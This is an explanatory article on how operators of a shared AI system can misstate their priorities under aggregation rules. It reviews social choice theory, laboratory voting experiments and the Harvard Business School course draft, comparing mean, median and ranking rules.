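# Strategic misreporting when stated priorities steer an AI system

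## Why an operator might misstate priorities

Strategic misreporting means stating false preferences to get a better result. Social choice theorists, who use mathematics to study how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, have studied it for decades, mainly in elections, committees and public budgets. Misreporting also arises when several people share one AI system. For example, a company may run a single assistant for five departments, or a developer may train one language model on the judgments of many people. In both cases somebody asks each person what the system should aim for, and a procedure turns the answers into the system's behaviour.

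Here, an operator is any person or group whose stated priorities help decide what the system does. The operator's true priorities are the ranking or weighting of goals that the operator wants the system to follow. A report is what the operator submits, such as a ranking, a set of weights or a series of comparisons. An aggregation rule combines all the reports into one decision, policy or set of weights. A misreport is a report that differs from the operator's true priorities, and an exaggeration is a misreport that overstates them.

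*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Three evaluators rate a response on a scale from 0 to 10. One of them thinks it deserves a 3 and suspects that the other two will each give it a 6. If she reports 3, the average would be 5. If she reports 0, the average would be 4, which is closer to the 3 she thinks the response deserves.

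Reports can also be wrong for reasons other than strategy. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists habit, fatigue and the context of a question among the reasons why people's choices differ from what they want, with strategic behaviour as a separate entry. These causes need different remedies. A tired evaluator makes the same slips whatever the aggregation rule, and if the slips fall in both directions, most of them will cancel out as more reports are collected. A strategic evaluator responds to the rule and to what the others will probably report. Under a different rule she might change her 0 back to a 3, and if more evaluators share her view, their zeros add up instead of cancelling. Common training methods do not make this distinction. They treat conflicting judgments as noisy readings of one shared truth, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and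 colleagues, 2026).

Sabotage is a different problem because a saboteur's true priority is for the system to behave badly. A rule that rewards honesty will therefore lead the saboteur to report that priority, and the system will take it into account. Whoever decides which operators may report is mostly responsible for keeping saboteurs out, though a rule that limits the influence of each report also limits the damage.

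A strategic misreport can also misstate the order of someone's preferences without exaggerating their strength. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh describe three voters choosing among a, b and c. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. The first voter will vote for a and the second for b. The third prefers c, then b, then a. If the third voter honestly votes for c, the result is a three-way tie, which elects a, that voter's last choice. If the third voter votes for b instead, b wins.

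### Dividing effort between two goals

Suppose five operators share a system that splits its effort between goal A and goal B, and each reports what percentage A should get. They truly want 20, 40, 55, 70 and 80. The mean rule averages the reports, so A gets 53 per cent if everyone is honest.

Suppose five operators want values of 20, 40, 55, 70 and 80, and the system uses the mean of their reports. If they all report honestly, the mean is 53, which is too low for the operator who wants 70. By reporting 100 instead, that operator can raise the mean to 59. But the others can misreport too. The operators who want 20 and 40 report 0 to pull the mean down, and the operator who wants 80 reports 100. The mean of 0, 0, 55, 100 and 100 is 51, so the operator who wants 55 can bring it to exactly 55 by reporting 75.

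| Situation | Reports | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone honest | 20, 40, 55, 70, 80 | 53 |
| Only the operator at 70 exaggerates | 20, 40, 55, 100, 80 | 59 |
| Nobody can gain by a further change | 0, 0, 75, 100, 100 | 55 |

In the last row, the operators at 20 and 40 still want less than 55 but have already reported zero, and those at 70 and 80 want more but have already reported the maximum. A set of reports is a Nash equilibrium if no operator can gain by changing only their own report.

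Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that this pattern is general. All an operator needs to know is what the outcome would be if he or she reported zero. If that figure already exceeds the operator's ideal, zero is the best report. If even the maximum report would leave the outcome short, the maximum is best. In between, there is a report that produces the ideal exactly. It follows that nearly everybody reports one of the two extremes, and that the equilibrium outcome is unique. It also has a neat formula,

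$$y^* = \mathrm{med}(b_1, \dots, b_n, W_1, \dots, W_{n-1}),$$

where med stands for the middle value, the $b_i$ are the operators' ideals in descending order, and $W_i$ is the combined voting weight of the first $i$ operators. For five operators with equal weight the $W_i$ are 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The nine numbers are then 20, 20, 40, 40, 55, 60, 70, 80 and 80, with 55 in the middle.

The misreporting moved the outcome only from 53 to 55, but it ruined the reports as information. Four of the five operators now report 0 or 100, and the average distance between two operators' figures has doubled from 30 points to 60. The outcome can also move far from the honest mean. If seven of ten operators want 70 and three want 0, the honest mean is 49. The three cannot exaggerate because their true ideal is already at the bottom of the scale, but the seven can all report 100 and get exactly 70.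 People with moderate ideals have the advantage because they have the most unused room on the scale. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) shows that in a large group, when the honest average is in the middle of the scale, the strategic outcome can be roughly 20 points to either side of it.

Renault and Trannoy cite a French training tax as evidence that people act this way. Firms have to pay the tax but may choose which schools and training programmes receive the money, so the overall allocation is a weighted mean of the firms' choices. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution, as the model predicts. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a firm that knows only one school or dislikes paperwork would do the same. Marchese and Montefiori ran the first laboratory experiment on the mean rule, and the outcome fell between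 the honest and the fully strategic one.

The median rule takes the middle report instead, which is 55 when the five operators are honest. If the operator at 70 reports 100, or anything else above 55, the middle report is still 55. Reporting below 55 can only lower the outcome, moving it further from 70. A report of 30, for example, would bring it down to 40. The same reasoning applies to the operator at 80 and, in reverse, to those at 20 and 40, while the operator at 55 already gets the outcome they want. The median rule is therefore strategyproof, which means that no operator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Strategyproofness is a much stronger property than Nash equilibrium, because an honest operator doesn't have to guess anything about the others.

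The argument assumes that operators have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one ideal point and outcomes on either side get worse the further they are from it. Suppose a new operator replaces the one at 80. The new operator wants 100, but would rather see goal A get little effort than about half. An honest report of 100 leaves the median at 55, while a report of 0 lowers it to 40. The new operator prefers 40 and so has a reason to misreport.

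Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask participants with single-peaked preferences only for their ideal points. He showed that if such a rule is strategyproof, treats participants alike, and is efficient, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, then it must be a median. The median is taken over the reports and some fixed ballots that the designer adds in advance, with fewer fixed ballots than participants.

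The fixed ballots, or phantoms, are useful because the plain median can ignore a minority. If three operators want 10 and two want 90, the median is 10, the same as if the two had not reported at all. The mean of their honest reports would be 42. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the median of all nine numbers is 40, and still no operator gains by lying. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, call a rule proportional if, when each operator wants everything spent on one goal, each goal's share of the budget equals the share of operators who back it. They prove that, for two goals, evenly spaced phantoms give the only strategyproof and proportional rule among those that treat operators alike and respond without jumps.

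Those phantoms equal the cumulative weights in Renault and Trannoy's formula. So, with equal weights, this rule produces from honest reports the same outcome that the mean rule reaches in equilibrium, after everyone has misreported strategically. A designer who likes that outcome can get it without the misreporting, and can also use the reports.

### Burying a rival in a ranking

Many systems collect rankings instead of percentages. The Borda count converts each ranking into points. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose three operators rank the options in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. Then A wins with 8 points, against 7 for B and 0 for C.

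The two who prefer B can report B, C, A. This moves the 2 points they were giving A to C, which has no chance of winning anyway, so B now wins by 7 points to 6. Ranking a strong rival below options that an operator actually likes less is known as burying.

Here both operators have to misreport, since one alone only gets a 7–7 tie. With more options, a single operator may be enough. In a lecture example from Shah and Micha, four options earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Two voters rank B, A, C, D and the third ranks A, B, C, D, so B wins by 8 to 7. If the third voter reports A, C, D, B, then A wins by 7 to 6. When critics raised this problem in the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda, after whom the rule is named, replied that his scheme was "intended only for honest men", according to the same slides.

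Retaliation makes matters worse. If the three operators who prefer A respond by burying B and reporting A, C, B, then A wins again with 6 points. But C, which all five consider the worst option, now has 5 points and beats B, which has 4. With three operators in each camp and everybody burying, A, B and C tie at 6 points each, and a coin toss might select the option that all six consider the worst. Exaggeration under the mean rule does less harm, because an operator who pushes too far overshoots and can correct the report.

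A common method of training AI systems closely resembles an old voting rule, the Borda count. In RLHF, developers usually fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs by how much someone prefers them, to a large set of pairwise comparisons. Halpern and colleagues explain that when the people making the comparisons disagree, the standard fitting method (the Bradley–Terry model) ranks outputs by their Borda scores. This is exact only when the reward model is fitted to the true share of people who prefer each output to each other one and is free to give every output its own score. In practice, comparisons are sparse, so the match is looser.

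### What the impossibility theorems rule out

One might hope for a cleverer ranking rule that leaves no room for burying or anything like it. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in independent work of 1975, proved that there isn't one worth having. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that takes a ranking from each operator, accepts every possible ranking, makes no use of chance and picks a single option. Any such rule has at least one of these features:

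- Some operator, in some situation, can gain by misreporting.
- One operator is a dictator, who always gets his or her first choice among the possible outcomes.
- No more than two options can ever win.

A dictatorship is exempt from the theorem because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's report counts. Majority voting between two options is exempt because the only possible lie is a vote for the option one likes less. A third option makes burying possible, since where an operator ranks C can affect whether A or B wins. Some rules prevent burying, but the theorem guarantees that some other way to gain by lying remains.

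Changing the format of the reports doesn't help either. Gibbard proved the 1973 result for game forms, which are procedures where each participant sends a message and the messages together determine the outcome. A message could be a ranking, a set of weights or a paragraph of text. A dominant strategy is a message that serves its sender best whatever the others send, and Gibbard showed that only trivial game forms guarantee everyone such a message whatever their preferences. The median rule is consistent with this result because it guarantees everyone a dominant strategy only when preferences are single-peaked.

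The theorem does not establish how often an opportunity to gain will arise or how hard it is to spot. Some researchers hoped that, under certain rules, calculating how to gain would be too difficult for anyone. In *Election Manipulation*, Mossel and Rácz review research on average cases and conclude that computational hardness cannot hide manipulation completely.

Rules that involve chance are more promising. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that use the rankings to set each option's probability of winning. One of them, random dictatorship, draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. It is strategyproof because an operator's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case the operator does best by having listed their true first choice. Another rule draws two options at random and lets a majority decide between them. This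 also removes any reason to lie, but the group may have to choose between two options that nobody likes.

By Gibbard's theorem, these examples cover nearly all the possibilities. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over unilateral rules, which only one voter can influence, and duple rules, which limit the outcome to a fixed pair of options. The theorem assumes that ballots contain no ties and that voters judge lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. If there are at least three options, and an option can never win when every voter ranks the same other option above it, the only strategyproof rules are lotteries over dictators. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the main result from rankings to messages of any kind, provided that the numbers of options, participants and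 possible messages are finite. Once one removes unneeded messages, keeping a dominant one for every possible set of utilities, the procedure is again a lottery over unilateral and duple procedures.

Random dictatorship is more reasonable than it sounds. In the ranking example, it would choose A with 60 per cent probability, B with 40 per cent, and never C. In the effort example, it would pick 20, 40, 55, 70 or 80 with equal probability, so its expected choice is 53, the same as the mean of the honest reports.

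A serious weakness of random dictatorship is that it ignores compromises. Suppose one operator values option A at 1 and option B at 0, a second values them the other way round, and both value a third option, M, at 0.9. Random dictatorship never picks M, so each operator expects 0.5 when both could have had 0.9 for certain. Gibbard showed that with three or more options, any strategyproof rule that never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer another lottery must make one person dictator.

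If a system makes the same kind of decision every day and draws a new operator each morning, its division of effort over the whole year is roughly the mean of the operators' reports. If the operators care only about that yearly division, the one who wants 70 will again report 100.

### What the theorems leave open

Restricting preferences has worked best so far, as the median shows, but it depends on an assumption about what operators want, which the designer can usually check only against their reports. Charging operators for the effect of their reports on everyone else can also work. Using chance works too, but with the drawback just described.

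Some designers would rather withhold information from operators. Endriss (2020), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, lists informational barriers among the standard responses to the theorems, along with restricted preferences and computational difficulty. Conitzer and colleagues accept that voters who don't know the other votes, or the rule, may have less incentive to manipulate, but compare relying on this to security through obscurity in computing. The protection looks especially weak for the mean rule. An operator only has to guess whether the others' reports will fall above or below his or her ideal, and Renault and Trannoy report that in large groups the equilibrium outcome approaches the same value whether or not the voters know each other's preferences.

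Lying may also have drawbacks for the operator. Renault and Trannoy's model assumes that a vote of 100 is as easy to cast as a vote of 70. But real operators may dislike lying, may have to defend their figures to colleagues, or may lose credibility when somebody compares their reports with their later actions. If these drawbacks outweigh the gain, an operator does better to report honestly, even under a rule that is not strategyproof.

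The gain from a single lie often shrinks as the group grows, which suggests settling for approximate truthfulness, a guarantee that no operator can gain more than a little by lying. Reporting 100 instead of 70 moves the mean by 6 points when there are five operators, but by only 0.3 points when there are a hundred. According to a result by Ehlers and colleagues, cited by Renault and Trannoy, the mean rule is the only one that treats everyone alike, respects unanimity and satisfies a weakened form of strategyproofness designed for large groups. The result applies when at least five people decide on several quantities at once and their preferences have no sudden jumps.

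Even when each operator gains little by lying, their lies together can have a large effect on the system. Suppose that 70 of the hundred operators want 70 and the other 30 want 0. The honest mean is 49. Each operator in the majority can raise it by only 0.3 points, which hardly seems worth a lie, but if all of them lie, the system ends up at 70. Approximate truthfulness therefore helps only if operators ignore small gains or if lying has at least a small downside for them.

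## A laboratory test of exaggeration when people divide a budget

Real decisions rarely show whether people exaggerate, because only operators know their own true priorities. In a laboratory, the experimenter can assign priorities by giving each participant an ideal outcome and paying them more the closer the group's decision comes to it. The experimenter can then compare each report with that participant's assigned ideal.

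Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, did this with 120 participants, mainly students, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in October 2015. Participants worked in fixed groups of five, and each group had to split 100 units among three public projects. Each person had an ideal split, for example 20 units for the first project, 20 for the second and 60 for the third, or (20, 20, 60) for short. All five submitted a split, a rule combined them, and each participant earned

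$$10 + \frac{760}{4 + d}$$

points for the round. Here $d$ is the distance between the outcome and the participant's ideal, found by adding up the differences on the three projects. A hundred points were worth one euro. An outcome exactly at the ideal paid 200 points, but a distance of only 4 cut this to 105, and a distance of 30 cut it to about 32.

Half of the participants used the mean rule and half used a version of the median rule. There were four sets of five ideals, and each group played three of them. In each set, participants played five rounds knowing only their own ideals, then three rounds knowing everyone's. After every round they saw the outcome but not the individual votes. Each participant voted 24 times, for a total of 2,880 votes.

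### Votes under the mean rule

With two projects, the mean rule has the single equilibrium that Renault and Trannoy described, in which nearly everybody reports one of the extremes. With three projects, the rule can have several equilibria, and in some of them everyone could do better under another split. But when all the ideals differ, at most one voter still gives something to every project. Any other voter sees one project getting too much and another getting too little, and moves units in their own report from the first to the second until the first has none.

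For each set of ideals, Puppe and Rollmann used the most obvious equilibrium as their prediction. In 18 of the 20 positions (four sets of five voters), the predicted vote gives all 100 units to a single project.

Only 5.70 per cent of votes under the mean rule were honest, or 6.18 per cent including the one position where honesty was the predicted vote. Another 35.76 per cent matched the prediction exactly, and 48.54 per cent came within 10 per cent of it. There are 5,151 ways to split 100 whole units among three projects, so participants didn't match the prediction by accident.

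Voters might have matched the prediction without much thought, though, since always giving everything to a favourite project will often do so. One of the four sets helps to rule this out. All five voters in it want project 3 to get the most, with ideals between 55 and 70 units. If they all gave it everything, it would get 100, which nobody wants. In the predicted equilibrium, three voters give everything to project 3, one gives everything to project 1 and one gives everything to project 2, which results in (20, 20, 60). A voter whose ideal is (30, 15, 55) should therefore report (100, 0, 0), because project 3 is already getting more than this voter wants.

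In this set, 10.83 per cent of the votes matched the prediction, compared with the 60 per cent that would have matched if everyone had simply backed a favourite. With other factors held constant, the votes were also about 23 units closer to participants' true ideals than those in the other three sets. So participants exaggerated less when it was harder to see how exaggerating would benefit them, which looks more like strategy than habit.

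Participants also learned quickly. In the rounds where they knew only their own ideals, the share of honest votes fell from 21.05 per cent in the first round to 2.34 per cent in the fifth. Under the mean rule, a participant can work out the total of the others' votes by multiplying the outcome by five and subtracting their own. After the first round of a set, 46.94 per cent of votes were exactly the best reply to the others' votes in the previous round. Hiding operators' priorities from one another is therefore weak protection against exaggeration if the decision recurs and everyone sees the result.

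Participants voted honestly even less often when they knew each other's ideals. Puppe and Rollmann attribute the drop to this knowledge, but the rounds in which participants had it always came last, so practice may explain part of the drop.

### A median that adds up to 100

The median rule is harder to apply to three projects because the medians may not add up to the budget. Suppose three voters want to divide 100 units as (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50). The median for every project is 50, so the group would have to spend 150 units. The normalized median rule, which the economist Klaus Nehring suggested, scales all three medians by the same factor so that they add up to 100. In this example, each project gets a third of the budget.

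The scaling creates an opportunity to gain by misreporting, as Puppe and Rollmann show in an example that they also used as one of their four sets:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1's ideal | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Voter 2's ideal | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Voter 3's ideal | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Voter 4's ideal | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Voter 5's ideal | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Medians if all are honest | 10 | 10 | 60 |
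| Outcome if all are honest | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| Medians if voter 1 reports (35, 35, 30) | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Outcome if voter 1 reports (35, 35, 30) | 20 | 20 | 60 |

When everyone is honest, the medians add up to only 80, so the rule multiplies them by 1.25 and project 3 gets 75 units, more than voter 1 wants. Her own 60 is the median for project 3, so she can lower it. If she reports 30 there, the medians add up to 50 and the rule doubles them, which gives her exactly (20, 20, 60). She has to assign the remaining 70 units to the first two projects, but her higher figures there don't affect the medians. As long as the others are honest, any split with exactly 30 for project 3 works equally well. The other four voters cannot gain by changing their honest votes in response.

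The voter cares most about Project 3 but ranks it last in her report. Someone checking the reports for exaggerated demands would not suspect a voter who asks for less of her main goal than she wants.

The lie would have raised voter 1's payment in this set from about 32 points to 200, a large gain by the standards of the experiment. A second set contained a similar opportunity, again for one voter who had to halve her main goal. No participant in either position cast a vote that secured the ideal in this way. They had little way of knowing how in the uninformed rounds, but in the informed rounds they could see all five ideals and had a calculator.

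This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Puppe and Rollmann counted only votes that would have delivered the voter's ideal exactly if the others were honest. Smaller lies in the same direction also help the voter. If voter 1 reports (30, 30, 40), the outcome is about (17, 17, 67) and she gets 54 points instead of 32. Participants who could gain by lying did vote about 14 units further from their ideals than those in a comparable position who could not. Some of them may have been trying to find the gain, or they may just have been confused.

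### False votes that gained nothing

In the other two sets, one voter's ideal is the median for all three projects, so the medians add up to 100 and the normalized median rule doesn't need to scale them. Puppe and Rollmann prove that nobody can then gain by misreporting if the others are honest. Across all four sets, honesty was the predicted vote under this rule, or one of several equally good ones, in 18 of the 20 positions.

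Even so, only 18.96 per cent of the votes were honest, about three times the share under the mean rule but far below what one would expect if people told the truth whenever a rule made it safe. The share fell from the first round to the last, as it did under the mean rule.

Nevertheless, 59.72 per cent of the votes were best responses to honest voting by the others. Most of these were false votes that left the voter no worse off than an honest vote. For example, one voter's ideal was (10, 20, 70) in a set where the medians were 25, 50 and 25. According to a table in Rollmann's doctoral thesis, *Voting over Resource Allocation*, from which the experiment comes, she could report anything up to 25 for the first project, anything up to 50 for the second and anything from 25 upwards for the third without changing the outcome. She could therefore report (0, 0, 100) with the same result as telling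 the truth.

A median rule guarantees at best that a lie never helps, not that it hurts. A lie usually makes no difference when the voter isn't pivotal, so someone who believes that exaggeration is generally a good idea will never see a result that corrects the belief. In a questionnaire after the experiment, some participants also wrote that they had "tried to irritate the others" in the rounds where nobody knew anyone else's ideal.

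Participants did respond to whether their vote mattered. When they knew all the ideals, those in the pivotal positions voted honestly 41.67 per cent of the time, compared with 18.98 per cent for the rest. Some economic theorists assume partial honesty, the idea that people tell the truth unless they can gain by lying. Puppe and Rollmann point out that their results don't support this assumption.

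About 40 per cent of all votes were not best responses. A tenth of all votes came from participants who missed a profitable lie, and roughly 30 per cent came from participants who could have done better by reporting their ideals if the others had been honest. Rules that make honesty safe are of limited use if participants don't realise that it is safe. A false vote by a non-pivotal participant doesn't change the outcome, but it still distorts any measure of disagreement computed from the reports.

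Groups made somewhat better decisions under the normalized median rule. Participants earned an average of 39.27 points a round, compared with 33.33 under the mean rule. When they knew each other's ideals, the gap widened to 43.41 against 34.22. Under the mean rule, none of the 288 group outcomes matched what honest voting would have produced, and only eight matched the predicted equilibrium, because a single unexpected vote can shift a mean.

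Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the ideals so that both rules lead to the same outcomes in the predicted equilibria. If every group had reached those outcomes, the average would have been about 62 points under either rule. The shortfall is much larger than the difference between the rules, and that difference depends partly on how the experiment paid people. An outcome exactly at one participant's ideal earned that person 200 points, while an outcome close to it earned far less. This favours a rule that often selects somebody's exact ideal. When Puppe and Rollmann compared plain distances instead, the normalized median still did better, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

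### Experiments with a single number

When a group decides a single quantity, the median rule needs no scaling and is fully strategyproof, so scaling can't explain false reports. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) asked participants with assigned preferences to vote on how much of a public good to provide. The experiment's in-between outcome would fit a group in which some people exaggerate and others don't. Veronica Block compared the mean and median rules directly in a 2014 doctoral thesis. According to Puppe and Rollmann, she too found that many non-pivotal voters under the median rule chose a false report that was no better than the truth.

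Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, ran a larger experiment with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. Groups of five had to agree on a number from 1 to 100, and each person lost one point for every unit between the result and their ideal number. Everyone knew all the ideal numbers and could watch the others' votes change on the screen for 20 to 25 seconds before the computer fixed the result. They did this about 80 times with changing partners, so they had nearly perfect conditions for learning to exaggerate.

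One third of the students used the mean rule, one third the median, and one third a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three. Some sports trim scores this way to stop a single judge from swinging the result, but one person can still shift a trimmed mean by exaggerating. Suppose the ideals are 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85. If everyone is honest, the trimmed mean is 35. If the person who wants 65 reports 100 instead, the rule drops the 100 but keeps the 85, and the result rises to about 42. Louis and colleagues prove that when voters can also coordinate their changes, trimming leaves nearly everybody reporting extremes unless it removes every report except the middle one.

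The students' votes were on average 20.28 points from their ideals under the mean rule, 19.53 under the trimmed mean and 12.54 under the median rule. The difference between the first two was not significant. The group results under the two averaging rules were a mixture of the strategic prediction and the honest outcome, with 77 per cent of the weight on the strategic prediction.

Who told the truth under the median rule depended on position:

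| Position of the voter's ideal in the group | Distance of vote from ideal, mean rule | Distance of vote from ideal, median rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | 16.98 | 2.78 |
| Second or fourth | 22.49 | 10.40 |
| Lowest or highest | 18.68 | 18.60 |

Under the median rule, the person in the middle, whose report normally decides the result, was almost completely honest. Those at the two ends misreported as much as they did under the mean rule. Louis and colleagues suggest that these people voted more or less at random because they had so little chance of affecting the result. The outcome was still within 2.30 points of the middle person's ideal on average, so the rule worked well for making the decision, even though many of the reports were useless as information about what people wanted.

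This pattern appeared in both experiments, although they differed in payments, number of projects and how they measured honesty. Puppe and Rollmann count a vote as honest only if it matches the participant's ideal exactly, which makes their participants look less honest than a measure of distance from that ideal would. The distances measured in Cyprus show that participants did misreport, but that the misreporting was concentrated among those whose votes mattered least.

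### From assigned ideals to real operators

The experiments show that ordinary students can work out how to exploit the mean rule within a few rounds, without help and with very little money at stake. Operators who care about the result and see it repeatedly could probably do the same, but it is much less clear how often they would.

One reason is that the participants in Karlsruhe were not really lying, because their instructions asked them to submit a vote without suggesting that it should reflect what they wanted. They therefore faced none of the drawbacks of lying that might restrain a real operator, such as having to defend a figure to colleagues. They were also anonymous and had no feelings about projects that existed only as numbers. These conditions make exaggeration easier than it would be in most organisations.

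Because their ideals were assigned, participants also did not have to work out what they wanted. A participant who knew that her ideal was (20, 20, 60) could calculate from there, whereas a real operator may be unsure whether a goal deserves 50 or 70 per cent. Such an operator can easily settle on a convenient number without deciding to misreport. The experiments do not show whether this uncertainty would increase or reduce exaggeration.

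Under the mean rule, 79 per cent of votes were already false in the first round of a set, so even a one-off decision would not be safe from misreporting. Some of those votes, though, came from people who had practised on an earlier set of ideals. Many real decisions are rarely repeated, which should favour honesty. For example, a company that sets an assistant's priorities once a year gives its departments few chances to learn from the last result.

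The finding that nobody exploited the normalized median would transfer least well. Participants were held back by the difficulty of the calculation, and real operators may have far more time, better tools and stronger reasons to try. In the example above, 71 of the 5,151 possible votes give voter 1 her ideal if the others are honest. Given a fair guess at the other reports, a short program that tries every vote would find one of these immediately. A designer who wants protection that doesn't depend on the calculation being too hard for operators needs one of the rules for three or more goals that are strategyproof by construction.

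The comparison between rules is more reliable than the percentages, because participants under each rule had the same ideals, information and payments. We can reasonably expect operators to exaggerate more under a mean than under a median, and many people who aren't pivotal to still report falsely under a median.

When preferences are real, researchers again can't observe them and have to ask. In *Participation in voting over budget allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) let students in Karlsruhe divide actual money between a campus bicycle workshop and a garden project, again under either a mean or a median rule. They tested whether the rule affects how many people vote and found no significant difference. One might have expected fewer people to vote under the median rule, because a vote always moves a mean a little but often leaves a median where it was.

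## Rankings submitted to matching, course and computing systems

No study published up to autumn 2026 appears to have compared what operators tell a shared AI system with what they privately want from it. The closest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from automated systems that use many people's rankings or requests to allocate scarce resources, such as course places, hospital jobs or computing time.

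### The Harvard course draft

Second-year students at Harvard Business School each took ten elective courses, and popular courses didn't have enough seats. From the mid-1990s the school allocated roughly 9,000 seats a year through a draft. Each student submitted a ranking of courses, and a computer put the students in random order. In the first round it went down the order and gave each student their highest-ranked course that still had a seat. In the second round it went back up the order, and it kept alternating until everyone had ten courses. Students could then exchange courses for others that still had room.

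The draft gives students a reason not to spend an early pick on a course that will still be available later. Suppose three students each take two of four courses, and every course has two seats:

| Student | True ranking | Courses if everyone is honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A and B |
| 2 | B, A, C, D | B and C |
| 3 | A, C, D, B | A and C |

Course A fills up in the first round, but B still has a seat in the second, so student 2 wasted the first pick on B. If student 2 lists A first, all three students ask for A in the first round, and whoever comes last in the random order misses it. Student 2 then gets A and B two times out of three. The rest of the time, student 2 gets B and C, the same as with an honest list.

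Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, prove that a simple form of misreporting never hurts the student who uses it. The student lists ten favourite courses, moves the ones that will fill up ahead of the ones that won't, and otherwise keeps them in order of preference. The proof assumes a class so large that one student's list doesn't affect when courses fill up. The student only has to know which courses will fill up, and the school supplied that information. After a compulsory trial run in May, it published the enrolment in every course and marked the full ones with asterisks to show how many times over they were oversubscribed.

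The school also asked students what they really wanted. In early May 2005, before the trial run, it invited them to rank their five favourite courses, and 460 did. It used the answers to adjust some class sizes, which gave students a mild reason to name the courses they wanted. Budish and Cantillon compared this survey with the lists that 916 students submitted in July for the real draft. They also ran their own survey the following January, after students had made their last course changes. The table counts the courses whose rankings differed significantly from those in the May survey:

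| Course in the trial run | Number of courses | Lower in July | Higher in July | Lower in January | Higher in January |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seats left | 47 | 26 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Full, no asterisk | 16 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Full, one asterisk | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Full, two or more asterisks | 12 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

In July, students ranked the courses they could count on lower and the ones that would fill early higher. That month, 41 of the 83 courses differed from the May survey, but by January only 13 did. If students had really changed their minds, for instance after hearing that a popular course was excellent, the change should have lasted until January.

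Only 163 students answered the January survey, so it would have missed smaller differences. Four of the 12 most oversubscribed courses were still higher in January, which suggests that some of the July rise was sincere. Sincere changes in preference are a less plausible explanation for the courses with seats left, since students had little reason to lose interest in 26 of them by July and regain it in most of them by January.

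These counts come from the 2010 working paper, and some of its figures changed before publication. In that version, 82.2 per cent of the students who took part in both May and July submitted lists consistent with a best response to everyone else's. A student whose favourites were all oversubscribed could pass this test with an honest list, so the figure doesn't measure how many students misreported.

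### What the students lost

To estimate the harm from misreporting, Budish and Cantillon simulated the draft thousands of times with either the submitted lists or reconstructed honest ones. The honest lists started with the five courses from the May survey and then followed the order of the July list. This probably understates the misreporting, because it treats everything below the top five as sincere. The final figures are in the *Web Appendix for "The Multi-unit Assignment Problem"* (Budish and Cantillon, 2011). A student who got exactly his or her ten favourite courses would have an average rank of 5.5.

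| Procedure | Students who got their favourite course | Average rank of a student's ten courses | Students who got all ten favourites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft with honest lists | 82.2% | 7.66 | 1.5% |
| Draft with submitted lists | 63.3% | 7.99 | 2.2% |
| Strategyproof alternative | 49.0% | 8.74 | 29.7% |

Part of the loss came from crowding. In the working paper, the two most popular courses were the true first choice of half the students but came first on 68 per cent of the submitted lists. About a quarter of their seats therefore went to students whose true first choice was another course. Courses at least twice oversubscribed filled after 2.61 rounds on average, instead of 3.78.

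The rest came from failed gambles, in which a student listed a crowded course above a preferred one and the preferred one filled up in the meantime. Budish and Cantillon found that, after a typical run, 84 per cent of students could have taken part in at least one swap that made everyone involved better off. These swaps covered 15 per cent of all seats, or 6 per cent under the strictest assumptions about which trades students wanted.

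Misreporting left about 45 per cent of students clearly worse off than honest reporting would have, and about 5 per cent clearly better off. For nearly all the others, the effect depended on how strongly they preferred one course to another. Students with unusual tastes gained because they could delay asking for their favourites and use their early picks on crowded courses. Students whose favourite was the most crowded course already ranked it first, so they could not exaggerate their preference for it. Gains under the mean rule also go to people who can still exaggerate.

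### A strategyproof rule that does worse

The strategyproof alternative in the table is random serial dictatorship, in which the computer draws a random order and gives the first student all ten of their courses before the second student gets any. Nobody can gain by misreporting, because the computer uses each list only once, to pick the best courses still available. But fewer students would have got their favourite course than under the draft, even with the misreporting that occurred in the draft.

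Budish and Cantillon call the reason callousness. Lucky students take their tenth choice, which they may barely care about, before unlucky students can ask for their first. The effect is easiest to see if everyone is honest, tastes are random and there are just enough seats. A student halfway down the order finds half the seats gone and so has a 50 per cent chance of having lost his or her favourite course. Averaged over the whole order, about half the students get their favourite. In an honest draft with $m$ courses each, the same student makes a first pick when only $1/(2m)$ of the seats have gone, so the share who get their favourite is about

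$$1 - \frac{1}{2m},$$

or 95 per cent when everyone takes ten courses.

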